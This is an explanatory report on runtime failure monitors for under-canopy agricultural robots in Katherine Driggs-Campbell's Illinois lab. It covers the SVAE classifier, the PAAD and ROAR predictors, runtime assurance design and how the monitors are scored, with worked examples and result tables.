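# Robot failure detection and prediction in Katherine Driggs-Campbell's lab

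## Why field robots need failure monitors

Robot failure detection means recognising, while a robot is working, that it has stopped doing its job or is about to. The software that does this, called a runtime monitor, runs alongside the robot's navigation system, reads the same sensors, and raises an alarm when something is wrong. Autonomous robots still fail often outside the laboratory, and a robot that keeps driving after a failure can damage itself and whatever it hits.

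Katherine Driggs-Campbell's research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has been building failure monitors since about 2020. The first, from that year, detects failures as they happen and classifies them by cause. Two networks from 2022 and 2023 predict failure from the path the robot plans to take. Another detector is for road vehicles rather than farm robots, and learns only from video of normal driving.

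Driggs-Campbell came to Illinois in 2019, after a doctorate at Berkeley and a postdoc at Stanford, and became an associate professor in 2025. Failure detection is one of several research areas on Driggs-Campbell's CV (2025), alongside crowd navigation, driver behaviour and factory robots. Much of the failure detection work goes back to one doctoral student, Tianchen Ji. Ji's dissertation, *Towards failure aware autonomy* (2024), which Driggs-Campbell supervised, starts from the premise that nobody can promise a failure-free robot in the foreseeable future. Ji describes the remaining work as preventing failures where possible, detecting the rest, and recovering from them.

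Girish Chowdhary, an Illinois roboticist, co-authored the 2020 and 2022 papers. He also co-founded EarthSense, the start-up that develops the robot in those papers, according to *Girish Chowdhary*, a profile on the site of the crop-research project RIPE. EarthSense supplied the data for the 2020 paper. This connection matters because a learned failure monitor like the one in that paper needs examples of failure, and EarthSense had recordings of a robot getting stuck in real fields.

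### The robot and the field

The robot is the TerraSentia, a four-wheeled machine that drives between rows of corn or sorghum, underneath the leaves, and collects data on the plants' traits. *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection for Unstructured and Uncertain Environments* (Ji, Vuppala and colleagues, 2020) reports that the robot weighs 15 kg and is 0.31 m wide, and that the lanes are about 0.8 m across. When centred, it has just under 25 cm to spare on each side. It carries a forward-facing camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The LiDAR sweeps a flat 270-degree arc in quarter-degree steps and returns roughly 1,080 distances per scan. The navigation software uses either sensor to locate the two rows and steer between them.

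Plants cause most of a field robot's problems. Low-hanging leaves and weeds block the view of the camera or the LiDAR (occlusion), and a leaf close to the lens can hide a clear lane. Often the leaf covers only one of the two sensors, so their readings of the same spot conflict. Wheel grip also changes over uneven soil, which makes the robot's actual speed and turning differ from what was commanded. The lane can also contain real obstacles. More motor torque may get the robot past a fallen stem or a stone, but not past a rooted weed or a large fallen plant.

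*Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2022) defines a failure as any state from which the robot cannot continue its assigned task without human intervention. In practice, someone has to switch off the autonomy, put the robot back on the centre line, and switch the autonomy on again. A robot that wanders through a gap between plants into the neighbouring lane has failed even without a collision, because it is no longer following its row.

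In one set of recordings that Ji and colleagues used for testing, the robot needed three resets in 750 m of ordinary field and eight in 550 m of dense weeds, or about one every 250 m and one every 70 m. At 0.6 m/s, the reference speed in the same paper's main dataset, a person would have to walk out to the robot about every seven minutes in the ordinary field and every two minutes in the weeds. Eleven resets are a small sample, and later navigation software may do better. But at similar rates, one person could not leave a robot alone for long, let alone look after several.

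In the lab's field-robot papers, "anomaly" means a navigation failure or behaviour that leads to one. Other robotics research uses the word more loosely. In *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018) stress that a robot can behave anomalously quite often without ever failing, and that a monitor that treats every anomaly as a failure will give its operator too many alarms.

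### Recognising a failure and predicting one

Suppose a TerraSentia is driving down the middle of its lane at 0.6 m/s when its navigation software gets the direction of the rows wrong, and the robot veers 10 degrees to the left. If nothing changes, its left side will hit the corn after about 1.4 m of travel, a little over two seconds later.

A reactive monitor classifies the current sensor readings. During most of those two seconds, the readings are only mildly unusual, with the wheels turning at normal speed and the lane somewhat tilted in the LiDAR scan. The pattern is much clearer once the robot is pressing against the corn stalks, and the monitor can then report a collision with good confidence. The alarm can still stop the motors and start a recovery, but it comes too late to prevent the collision.

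Failure prediction also uses the robot's own plan as input. The TerraSentia's controller computes a path for the next stretch of driving, follows the first part of it, and then computes a new one. In the lab's field-robot work, the monitor takes ten points along this path and estimates the probability that the robot will have failed by the time it reaches each one. Ji and colleagues call this proactive anomaly detection. The points extend 1.8 m ahead, or about three seconds of driving, and this span is the prediction horizon. In the example, the corn lies 1.4 m along the path, inside the horizon, so a good predictor would give low probabilities for the first points and high ones for the last two or so. The time between the alarm and the failure is the lead time, which could be as much as two seconds here.

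Prediction has its own weaknesses. It needs a controller that plans ahead, and it evaluates only the planned path, so it may miss a failure if the robot slides off that path on loose soil. Prediction is also harder than detection. A robot that swings to within a few centimetres of the stalks and then corrects itself is briefly in much the same position as one about to crash, and a monitor that warns early has less evidence to distinguish them.

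### Scoring a monitor

Accuracy, the share of moments that a monitor classifies correctly, is nearly useless here because failures are rare. In the 2022 test data, 689 of 6,869 data points counted as anomalous, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 90 percent of the time.

Researchers therefore use two other quantities. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of failures that the monitor catches. Take an invented season with ten real failures, and a monitor that outputs a probability of failure and raises an alarm whenever the probability passes a threshold:

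| Alarm threshold | Alarms raised | Correct alarms | Precision | Recall | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R). It stays close to the lower of the two, so a monitor cannot score high by raising an alarm constantly, which gives perfect recall but poor precision, or by raising only one alarm, for its most confident prediction.

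An F1-score measures a monitor's performance at one threshold, while the PR-AUC covers all thresholds. It is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall as the threshold changes. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the share of failures in the data, so PR-AUC scores are hard to compare between datasets with different failure rates.

Neither number accounts for lead time, which is a serious omission for a monitor meant to give early warning. An alarm a tenth of a second before a collision can count as much as an alarm two seconds before it, although only the earlier one gives the robot a chance to respond.

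### What happens after the alarm

An alarm is useful only if something acts on it. Runtime assurance is the established design for connecting alarms to actions. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with the case of an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet left.

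In its simplest form, the Simplex architecture, the design works like this:

1. The main controller proposes a command. It can be a human pilot, a neural network, or any other controller too complex for engineers to verify in full.
2. The monitor checks whether the machine is about to cross a safety boundary.
3. A switching rule passes the command through if there is no danger. Otherwise it hands control to the fallback.
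4. The fallback, a simple controller with a single purpose, brings the machine to a safe state. The switching rule then gives control back, either as soon as the danger has cleared or after some further condition, such as a human's approval.

In the standard version, engineers only have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, all of which can be small. Because the main controller doesn't need to be verified, they can retrain or replace it without starting the safety case again.

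A monitor must guard the set of states from which the fallback can still succeed, which is smaller than the set of states in which the robot has not yet failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall. At two feet from the wall and 100 miles per hour, the car has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. For a car at speed v and distance d from the wall, with a maximum braking deceleration a, braking can prevent the crash only if v² ≤ 2ad. Even an accurate alarm is useless if it comes after the car has stopped meeting this condition.

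The same arithmetic applies to the TerraSentia. Assume, for illustration, that the fallback is to stop, that braking begins half a second after the alarm, and that the robot then slows at 1 m/s². At 0.6 m/s, it travels 0.30 m before braking and another 0.18 m while braking. The alarm must therefore come at least 0.48 m before the robot reaches the corn, which is a lead time of 0.8 seconds. A reactive monitor that triggers only on contact has a lead time of zero. A predictor with a three-second horizon leaves more than enough time to stop, provided that it raises the alarm early in that window.

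A monitor can intervene too early. Auto GCAS's designers put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third, and Hobbs and colleagues credit this order with winning the pilots' acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, a sudden climb with no ground in the way, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. So the designers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on these trials, they counted a recovery as free of nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

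A false alarm on a farm stops the work, and if the robot calls for help, someone has to walk through the field to reach it. A monitor that makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm on one in a thousand could interrupt the robot 36 times an hour. Ji and colleagues warn in their 2020 paper that an over-sensitive detector would keep interrupting normal operation, while an insensitive one would miss harmful failures. The right balance depends on the machine. For a 15 kg robot moving at less than walking pace, a missed failure will usually mean a bent stalk or a stuck robot, so there is a fair case for tolerating some misses to reduce false alarms.

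The lab's 2020, 2022 and 2023 papers cover one part of runtime assurance, though they do not use the term. They supply a monitor and suggest responses, but none of them supplies a verified switch or a verified fallback. The 2020 paper's suggestions are quite specific: reverse and plan a new path after a collision with the row, apply more torque at an obstacle the robot can drive over, and call for help at one it cannot.

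A Simplex monitor often simulates the fallback to check that it would still succeed if it took over now. The lab's predictors instead estimate whether the main controller's plan will fail. A high probability of failure does not establish that the robot could still stop before reaching the corn. The difference may be small for a slow ground robot, which can halt almost anywhere within about half a metre, but someone would have to show that.

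Stopping also leaves a robot stranded in a row of corn, and often only a person can free it. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) presents a planner that chooses a route for one person who must walk to several stranded robots. It weighs the distance each robot could cover once freed against the time it takes to reach it. On a simulated farm with four, six or nine robots, the whole job finished about 2 to 5 percent sooner with this planner than with the best of four simpler rules, although robots waited longer for help than under two of those rules. The simulation assumes that every failure is known the moment it occurs, which on a real farm would require a reliable monitor on each robot.

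## 2020: recognising a failure and its cause

A stuck robot needs a different response depending on what stopped it. The lab's first monitor, the supervised variational autoencoder (SVAE) that Ji and colleagues presented in 2020, therefore sorts each moment of driving into one of four classes. Each failure class has its own recovery:

| Class | What is happening | Suggested recovery |
|---|---|---|
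| Normal | The robot follows the centre line | None |
| Row collision | The robot has left the centre line and run into the crop | Reverse and plan a new path |
| Untraversable obstacle | The robot has stopped at something too large or too firmly rooted to drive over | Call for help |
| Traversable obstacle | The robot has stopped or slowed sharply at something it could drive over, such as a fallen stem or a stone | Apply more motor torque |

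Many earlier detectors only separated normal readings from unusual ones. Identifying the cause of a failure requires labelled examples of each kind, so Ji and colleagues gave every data point in their recordings one of the four labels. They tested the classifier only on recordings.

### How a variational autoencoder works

The LiDAR scan is the difficult input because it contains 1,080 distances, many of them disturbed by leaves. A classifier trained on few failures can easily fit details that happen to recur in those examples. But the distances are far from independent. The robot's angle to the lane, its sideways position and the distance to the nearest object ahead are enough to roughly predict most of the scan.

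Hidden quantities of this kind are called latent variables. *Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders* (Doersch, 2016) gives the example of a handwritten digit, where the choice of digit, its slant and its stroke width determine most of the pixels, although the image lists none of them.

An autoencoder is a neural network that finds latent variables without labels for them. Its encoder compresses the input to a short list of numbers, the code, and its decoder rebuilds the input from the code alone. Training adjusts both to shrink the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Because the code is short, the rebuilt version can closely match the original only if the code captures whatever determines most of the input.

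*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder. For each number in the code, its encoder outputs a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² instead of a single value. During training, the decoder receives a random draw from this curve, z = μ + σε, where ε is noise from a standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1). Because all the randomness is in ε, the training procedure can still calculate how a small change in μ or σ affects the error. The random draws also force the decoder to produce similar scans from neighbouring codes, which makes it harder for the network to memorise each training scan.

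### From 1,080 distances to a class

SVAE adds a classifier to this design. Once trained, it handles each reading in four steps:

1. It cuts off all distances at 1.8 m, a little over twice the width of the lane, and rescales them to run from 0 to 1.
2. The encoder, which has one hidden layer of 128 units, compresses the 1,080 distances to two latent numbers, z₁ and z₂. It outputs a mean and a variance for each.
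3. Six more numbers join these four: the speeds of the left and right wheels, and the average distance to surrounding objects in four 15-degree sectors that together cover the 60 degrees straight ahead.
4. The classifier, with one hidden layer of 64 units, turns the ten numbers into a probability for each of the four classes.

The decoder is not used at this stage, because it served only to improve the encoder during training. The layer sizes imply that the remaining network has about 140,000 adjustable weights, which is very few for a neural network.

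### Why the network also learns to rebuild the scan

Training adjusts the encoder, decoder and classifier together to minimise a single quantity, the loss. For a reading with scan x, latent numbers z and correct class y, the loss is

−E[log p(x|z)] + KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)] − α log q(y|x)

and the training procedure adds this up over all the training data. The three parts are:

- The reconstruction error, −E[log p(x|z)], averages over the random draws of z. Apart from a constant, it is proportional to the squared difference between the real scan and the rebuilt one.
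- The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's bell curves depart from the standard one. For one latent number it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. It keeps the codes close together around zero.
- The classification error, −log q(y|x), is about 0.1 if the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 90 percent, and 2.3 if it gives it 10 percent. Its weight, α, is a tenth of the number of data points.

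Ji and colleagues found that a larger α did not necessarily produce a better classifier. They argue that rebuilding the scan forces the encoder to learn features of the whole scan, such as the tilt of the rows, and that a network with less weight on this task generalises worse to new data.

Le, Patterson and White (2018), in *Supervised autoencoders*, provided some theory behind this by studying networks that both predict a label and rebuild their input. For linear networks, they proved that replacing one training example changes the prediction error by an amount inversely proportional to the number of examples. A predictor with this kind of stability tends to perform about as well on new data as on its training data. The proof does not cover SVAE, which is not linear. However, Le and colleagues also ran experiments on nonlinear networks, and including the reconstruction error never reduced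 performance and sometimes improved it.

The benefit probably depends on how much data there is. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, note that with enough data, a network trained purely to classify typically makes fewer errors. Failures in a field are rare, so a failure monitor is unlikely to have that much data.

None of the 2020 experiments removed only the reconstruction error, so they cannot show how much it contributed. Ji and colleagues came closer to measuring this in 2022, when they reused the LiDAR encoder in their failure predictor. The predictor's F1-score fell from 0.645 to 0.622 when they trained it without the reconstruction error.

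### What the two numbers came to represent

After training, Ji and colleagues fed the decoder a grid of values for z₁ and z₂ and examined the scans it produced. As z₁ increased, the points in front of the robot moved further away, so z₁ represented how open the view ahead was. As z₂ increased, the rows swung from right to left, so z₂ represented their direction relative to the robot. The network learned to use the numbers this way without being designed to.

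These two quantities largely separate the classes. In normal driving, the view ahead is open and the rows are straight. In a row collision, the rows are tilted. At an untraversable obstacle, the rows are fairly straight but the view ahead is blocked.

Two numbers can hold little more than that. The rebuilt scans were off by an average of 0.388 m per point, almost half the width of the lane.

### Results on the 2019 field data

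The recordings come from corn and sorghum fields between August and October 2019, with the robot driving itself or under remote control. Ji and colleagues used 80 percent of the readings for training and 20 percent for testing. The two sets came from separate runs, so near-identical neighbouring readings could not appear in both. Because most readings were normal, the researchers removed some normal ones from the training set and repeated some of the failures.

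The paper does not give the number of readings, but its percentages fit a test set with 73 readings of row collisions, 90 of untraversable obstacles and 114 of traversable ones. These readings probably came from far fewer incidents, since one incident can produce many readings.

Ji and colleagues compared SVAE with four other methods:

- A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network, maps all the inputs directly to a class.
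- PCA + MLR compresses the scan to 30 numbers with principal component analysis, a standard linear method, and then applies a simple linear classifier.
- Two-stage training first trains a variational autoencoder only to rebuild scans, and then trains a classifier on its codes.
- Single-input SVAE feeds the wheel speeds and average distances into the encoder together with the scan.

They trained each method ten times from different random starting weights. The table gives the average percentage of readings in each class that the method classified correctly:

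| Method | Normal | Row collision | Untraversable | Traversable | Average | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 99.0 | 59.0 | 4.2 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 0.63 |
| PCA + MLR | 97.9 | 78.1 | 2.2 | 96.8 | 68.8 | 0.73 |
| Two-stage | 98.5 | 79.9 | 49.9 | 87.5 | 78.9 | 0.81 |
| Single-input SVAE | 99.5 | 80.4 | 45.0 | 84.9 | 77.5 | 0.82 |
| SVAE | 98.9 | 82.2 | 58.5 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 0.84 |

The average counts all four classes equally, however rare they are. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance and equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of readings the method classifies correctly and c is the share expected by chance.

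SVAE has the best average, but its lead over two-stage training is only 3.1 points. About 70 percent of that lead comes from untraversable obstacles, where SVAE was right on roughly eight more of the 90 readings. The ten training runs used the same fields and season and varied only the starting weights, so they provide little evidence about whether the lead would hold elsewhere.

Untraversable obstacles were the hardest class for every method. PCA + MLR classified 81 percent of them as row collisions. Ji and colleagues suggest that SVAE did worst on this class because the obstacles vary so much in size and shape and the class had the fewest training examples. A LiDAR scan also cannot show whether a plant is rooted in the ground.

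When SVAE misclassified a failure, it almost always chose the wrong cause rather than labelling the reading normal. It labelled about one in 90 untraversable-obstacle readings as normal, and no readings from the other two failure classes. PCA + MLR missed equally few failures, but raised twice as many false alarms. If the robot's only response to a failure were to stop, this much simpler method would be a serious alternative.

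These mistakes matter more when the robot chooses how to recover based on the cause of the failure. SVAE classified 21 percent of untraversable-obstacle readings as traversable, which would make the robot push against something it cannot move. Ji and colleagues propose treating both kinds of obstacle alike, trying more torque first and calling for help if that fails. They say this would not damage the plants as long as the monitor has not reported a row collision. But SVAE classified 18 percent of row-collision readings as obstacles, and in those cases the robot would push harder into the crop.

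### How many of the alarms would be right

Ji and colleagues call the per-class percentages "precision", but they are recall, because the percentages in their confusion matrices add up to 100 for each actual class. The figure of 82.2 percent is therefore the share of row-collision readings that SVAE recognised, not the share of its row-collision alarms that were right.

The difference is large when failures are rare. SVAE classified 0.62 percent of normal readings as row collisions, 0.08 percent as untraversable obstacles and 0.36 percent as traversable obstacles, a total of 1.06 percent. If a robot produced 10,000 normal readings and 100 failure readings, SVAE would raise about 106 false alarms and about 100 correct ones. Roughly half of its alarms would be false, even though it classifies 98.9 percent of normal readings correctly.

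With 1,000 failure readings instead of 100, about 90 percent of the alarms would be right. With ten, only about 9 percent would be. Neglecting this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill. Axelsson writes about computer security, and he expects staff who receive mostly false alarms to learn to ignore every alarm.

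Single-input SVAE raised the fewest false alarms, though another method had the best average. It flagged 0.53 percent of normal readings, so with 100 failures per 10,000 normal readings, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct.

At ten readings a second, 10,000 normal readings take about 17 minutes, so 106 false alarms would be about six a minute. The robot might be interrupted much less often, because false alarms may come in bursts and it could wait for several alarms in a row before stopping. Ji and colleagues plotted the output for one test run, in which SVAE interrupted the robot only when necessary and caught most of the failures. One run is not enough to estimate how often a farmer would have to deal with a false alarm.

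### Fixed classes and late alarms

SVAE has to assign every reading to one of its four classes. For example, none of the three failure classes fits a robot that has wandered through a gap into the next lane. Adding a class for this would require collecting and labelling examples and retraining the network.

A more serious problem is the timing of the alarm, because all three failure classes describe a robot that has already crashed, stopped or slowed down. *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection* (Schreiber, Ji and colleagues, 2023) counts SVAE among the reactive methods, and Ji and colleagues (2022) concede that such methods do not necessarily make a robot safer. The delay matters most in a row collision. A robot stopped in front of a weed does no further harm by standing still, and the diagnosis can still guide the recovery.

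## 2022–2023: predicting failure from the planned path

Ji and colleagues designed their 2022 monitor, the proactive anomaly detection network (PAAD), to warn of failures before they happen. It uses the robot's planned path and sensor readings to predict the probability of failure at each of ten points along that path. Unlike SVAE, it does not identify the cause of a failure.

### From a path to ten probabilities

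At each moment, PAAD processes its inputs in five steps:

1. It draws the planned path as a curve on a blank image of 240 by 320 pixels, from the camera's point of view. Laid over the camera picture, the curve would cover the ground that the robot is about to cross. A small convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, turns the drawing into 64 numbers, the path features.
2. A much larger convolutional network turns the camera picture into 64 camera features. This network had already learned to estimate the robot's heading and position within a crop row, and Ji and colleagues kept its weights fixed.
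3. An encoder like SVAE's compresses the LiDAR scan, this time to 32 latent numbers instead of two. The mean and variance of each make up 64 LiDAR features.
4. An attention module combines the camera and LiDAR features.
5. A final network combines the result with the path features and outputs ten probabilities of failure.

The attention module adjusts how much each sensor contributes. From each sensor's features it computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. In the output for sensor i, sensor j has the weight

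wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of a key and the sum runs over both sensors. The output is the average of the two values with these weights, and the module then adds the original features back in. When a leaf covers the camera, the network can learn to produce a weak match for the camera's key, so that most of the weight goes to the LiDAR.

The training loss is the same as SVAE's, except that ten yes-or-no predictions replace the choice between four classes.

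The labels come from human interventions. The robot recorded whether its autonomy was on, so the data show when a person switched it off after a failure. Each data point has ten labels, one for whether the robot has failed by each of the next ten time steps. The recordings came from routine tests of the navigation software, so the labels required no extra data collection. The labels also cover failures that fit none of SVAE's classes.

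### Why draw the path

Two systems from Berkeley had already predicted failure from a camera image and a list of future commands. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) trained a network on 17.4 km of sidewalk driving, during which a person took control 1,926 times. The network predicts whether a sequence of steering commands will lead to another takeover. *BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used no human labels. Its robot drove semi-randomly for 42 hours and used its LiDAR and motion sensors to label collisions and bumpy ground. This method only works where collisions are acceptable, and they would rarely be acceptable among crops.

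Both systems use their predictions to steer. LaND's planner compares 8,192 command sequences at each step and carries out the first command of the best one. On new sidewalks, the robot averaged 87.5 m between takeovers with LaND. It averaged 13.4 m with a network trained to imitate its driving in the same recordings, excluding the driving within 2 m of a takeover. PAAD evaluates only the path the controller has already chosen. Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell (2025) explain in *Do You Know the Way?* that the lab's predictors were not used for navigation because evaluating many candidate paths takes too much computation.

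Ji and colleagues argue that raw commands are a poor input in a cornfield. Wheel grip keeps changing, so the commands contain many small corrections that give little information about where the robot is going. A path adds up the effects of successive commands, so brief corrections in opposite directions largely cancel out. Drawing the path from the camera's viewpoint also makes it easier to relate the robot's route to the plants.

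To test this, they paired one camera image with several future motions. Three networks that used commands predicted normal driving for every motion, so they evidently relied on the image alone. PAAD's predictions changed with the path, and it predicted failure for paths that led into the crop.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of drawing the path, because the networks also differ in other ways. Ji and colleagues did not test a version of PAAD that received commands instead of a path.

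### Results on the 2020 field data

The main dataset covers 4.1 km of driving in cornfields in September and October 2020. Ji and colleagues trained on five days of recordings and tested on two others. The training set has 29,292 data points, of which 2,258 are anomalous. Each failure makes about ten successive data points anomalous before it begins, so the 689 anomalous points in the test set probably come from no more than about 70 failures.

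The table compares PAAD with three other networks and with five altered versions of itself. CNN-LSTM is the design used in LaND and BADGR. Cui et al. is a network for predicting the movements of road vehicles, and NMFNet is a navigation network that combines data from several sensors. In this comparison, all three use the same pretrained camera network as PAAD.

| Method | Inputs | F1-score | PR-AUC |
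|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | Camera, commands | 0.535 | 0.699 |
| Cui et al. | Camera, commands | 0.575 | 0.747 |
| NMFNet | Camera, LiDAR, commands | 0.565 | 0.755 |
| PAAD, LiDAR only | LiDAR, path | 0.524 | 0.674 |
| PAAD, camera only | Camera, path | 0.570 | 0.778 |
| PAAD without attention | Camera, LiDAR, path | 0.594 | 0.790 |
| PAAD without reconstruction | Camera, LiDAR, path | 0.622 | 0.800 |
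| PAAD, path drawn from above | Camera, LiDAR, path | 0.638 | 0.797 |
| PAAD | Camera, LiDAR, path | 0.645 | 0.828 |

PAAD had an F1-score of 0.645 and a PR-AUC of 0.828, while the best scores among the other networks were 0.575 and 0.755. Random guessing would give a PR-AUC of about 0.1 at most.

The closest comparison between using a path and using commands is between the camera-only version and Cui et al. The camera-only version has a higher PR-AUC (0.778 vs. 0.747) but a slightly lower F1-score. Adding LiDAR through the attention module raised the F1-score from 0.570 to 0.645, a larger gain than can be clearly attributed to the drawn path. NMFNet also uses both sensors but did no better than Cui et al. on F1-score, so how the sensors are combined seems to matter.

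### The real-time test

Ji and colleagues then ran the monitors on another 1.3 km of driving, 750 m in ordinary field and 550 m in dense weeds. The recordings, which Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues (2022) released with their code, come from six runs on other days. A camera-based navigation program steered the robot in these runs, whereas PAAD's training data came from driving with a LiDAR-based program.

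The camera-based program averaged 485 m per intervention over more than 25 km of testing in *Learned Visual Navigation for Under-Canopy Agricultural Robots* (Sivakumar, Modi and colleagues, 2021). In PAAD's test it failed 11 times, about once every 120 m, so the fields in that test were unusually difficult.

For comparison, Ji and colleagues added a simple LiDAR rule that reports a failure when objects within 0.3 m block 85 percent of the view ahead.

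| Monitor | Failures caught, ordinary field | False alarms, ordinary field | Failures caught, weeds | False alarms, weeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR rule | 2 of 3 | 10 | 2 of 8 | More than 40 |
| Cui et al. | 3 of 3 | 20 | 8 of 8 | More than 40 |
| NMFNet | 3 of 3 | 7 | 6 of 8 | 19 |
| PAAD | 3 of 3 | 1 | 7 of 8 | 8 |

PAAD caught 10 of the 11 failures. With only 11 failures, the 95 percent Wilson confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 62 to 98 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because failures in the same field on the same day tend to resemble each other. Cui et al.'s method caught all 11 but raised more than 60 false alarms, compared with nine for PAAD.

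PAAD's advantage in false alarms is large enough to be convincing despite the small sample, but in the weeds it still raised more false alarms than correct ones. Its eight false alarms in 550 m would be about one every two minutes at 0.6 m/s, roughly as often as the robot failed there. Ji and colleagues found that most of PAAD's mistakes involved dense weeds on the path or near misses.

Ji and colleagues tested PAAD by replaying recorded sensor readings. PAAD processed the data in real time, but its alarms could not stop the robot or change its course. Ji and colleagues also did not report how far ahead of each failure the alarms came. The ten detections therefore do not show that the robot could have avoided those failures.

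### How early the alarm comes

The prediction horizon is 1.8 m, or three seconds at 0.6 m/s, but the alarm rule uses up much of this time. It combines the ten probabilities y₀ to y₉ into one anomaly score:

s = (y₀ + γy₁ + γ²y₂ + … + γ⁹y₉) / (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹)

The discount factor γ gives less weight to points further ahead, where predictions are less certain. PAAD computes the score ten times a second and raises an alarm when three scores in a row exceed 0.5.

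Ji and colleagues do not give the value of γ, so this example uses 0.9. In it, PAAD correctly locates the coming failure, predicting a failure probability of 0.1 for each point before it and 0.9 for each point from there on. The points are a third of a second apart, and the ten weights add up to 6.51.

- With the failure four steps ahead, the points before it have a total weight of 3.44 and the rest 3.07. The score is (0.1 × 3.44 + 0.9 × 3.07) / 6.51 = 0.48, which is too low.
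- With the failure three steps ahead, the totals are 2.71 and 3.80, and the score is 0.57.

The score therefore first exceeds 0.5 one second before the failure. The third score in a row comes 0.2 seconds later, so the alarm sounds about 0.8 seconds before the failure. The result depends on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Time to failure when the score first exceeds 0.5 | Lead time of the alarm | Distance left at 0.6 m/s |
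|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no discount) | 1.33 s | 1.1 s | 0.68 m |
| 0.9 | 1.00 s | 0.8 s | 0.48 m |
| 0.8 | 0.67 s | 0.5 s | 0.28 m |

The robot needs 0.48 m to stop under the braking figures assumed earlier. It would stop just as it reached the corn with a discount factor of 0.9, and would hit the corn with a factor of 0.8.

Better predictions would not remove this limit. Even if every probability were 0 or 1 and all points had equal weight, the score would exceed 0.5 only once six of the ten points lay beyond the start of the failure, so the lead time would still be about 1.1 seconds. With this scoring rule, an alarm can come earlier only if PAAD also gives high probabilities to points before the failure. A rule that reacted to a few high probabilities at the far end of the path would warn sooner, but it would probably also raise more false alarms.

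The labels may shorten the warning further, because they mark a failure as starting when a person switches off the autonomy, which may be some time after the robot has hit something. If that delay were typically half a second, PAAD would learn to predict failures half a second late, and a lead time of 0.8 seconds would shrink to 0.3.

Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, make the related criticism that people usually judge the driving unsafe well before they intervene. They retrained PAAD and LaND's network for a different robot at off-road sites, with their own alarm rules tuned to ten false alarms an hour. PAAD caught 26 of 142 hazards, 19 of them more than two seconds before the human intervened, and LaND's network caught 12. Many of the hazards were slopes that looked drivable, which pose a different problem from leaves and corn stalks.

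### ROAR: remembering a clear lane

PAAD uses only the current sensor readings. If leaves block the camera and the LiDAR at the same time, the attention module cannot compensate by giving more weight to the other sensor, and PAAD may report a failure in an empty lane. The robot usually had a clear view a moment earlier. If its view is blocked for one second, it drives only 0.6 m in that time, through a stretch its sensors have already covered.

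Recurrent occlusion-aware anomaly detection (ROAR), which Schreiber and colleagues published in 2023, adds a memory to PAAD's design. The memory, called the state, is a list of 64 numbers that all start at zero. The attention module combines the state with the path, camera and LiDAR features, so it handles four items instead of two. The module's output for the state becomes the state for the next reading, and a limit of −10 to 10 on each number keeps the state from growing without bound.

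Schreiber and colleagues reasoned that the past matters little while the sensors have a clear view. Two small networks therefore estimate whether something is blocking each sensor. The attention module takes the state's query from the inner layers of these networks, so it can use the memory differently when the view is blocked.

Training these two networks required new labels. Schreiber and colleagues labeled the LiDAR as blocked if the median distance across the central 215 degrees of its scan was below 0.3 m. For the camera, they used thresholds on sharpness and contrast and then corrected the labels by hand, because glare could make a usable picture look blocked. ROAR needs these labels only for training. Its extra parts do not noticeably slow it down, since PAAD and ROAR both took about 5 milliseconds per prediction on a desktop graphics card.

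Schreiber and colleagues used the same recordings and the same split by day, with slightly revised labels. They trained each network five times from different random starting weights. "Best run" in the table means the run with the highest PR-AUC.

| Method | Average PR-AUC | Average F1-score | Best run PR-AUC | Best run F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | 0.568 | 0.429 | 0.577 | 0.397 |
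| NMFNet | 0.655 | 0.559 | 0.717 | 0.567 |
| Graph Fusion | 0.775 | 0.618 | 0.807 | 0.621 |
| PAAD | 0.790 | 0.604 | 0.817 | 0.606 |
| ROAR, camera only | 0.758 | 0.574 | 0.797 | 0.599 |
| ROAR without memory | 0.766 | 0.542 | 0.783 | 0.543 |
| ROAR without occlusion estimates | 0.762 | 0.644 | 0.832 | 0.636 |
| ROAR | 0.800 | 0.639 | 0.834 | 0.692 |

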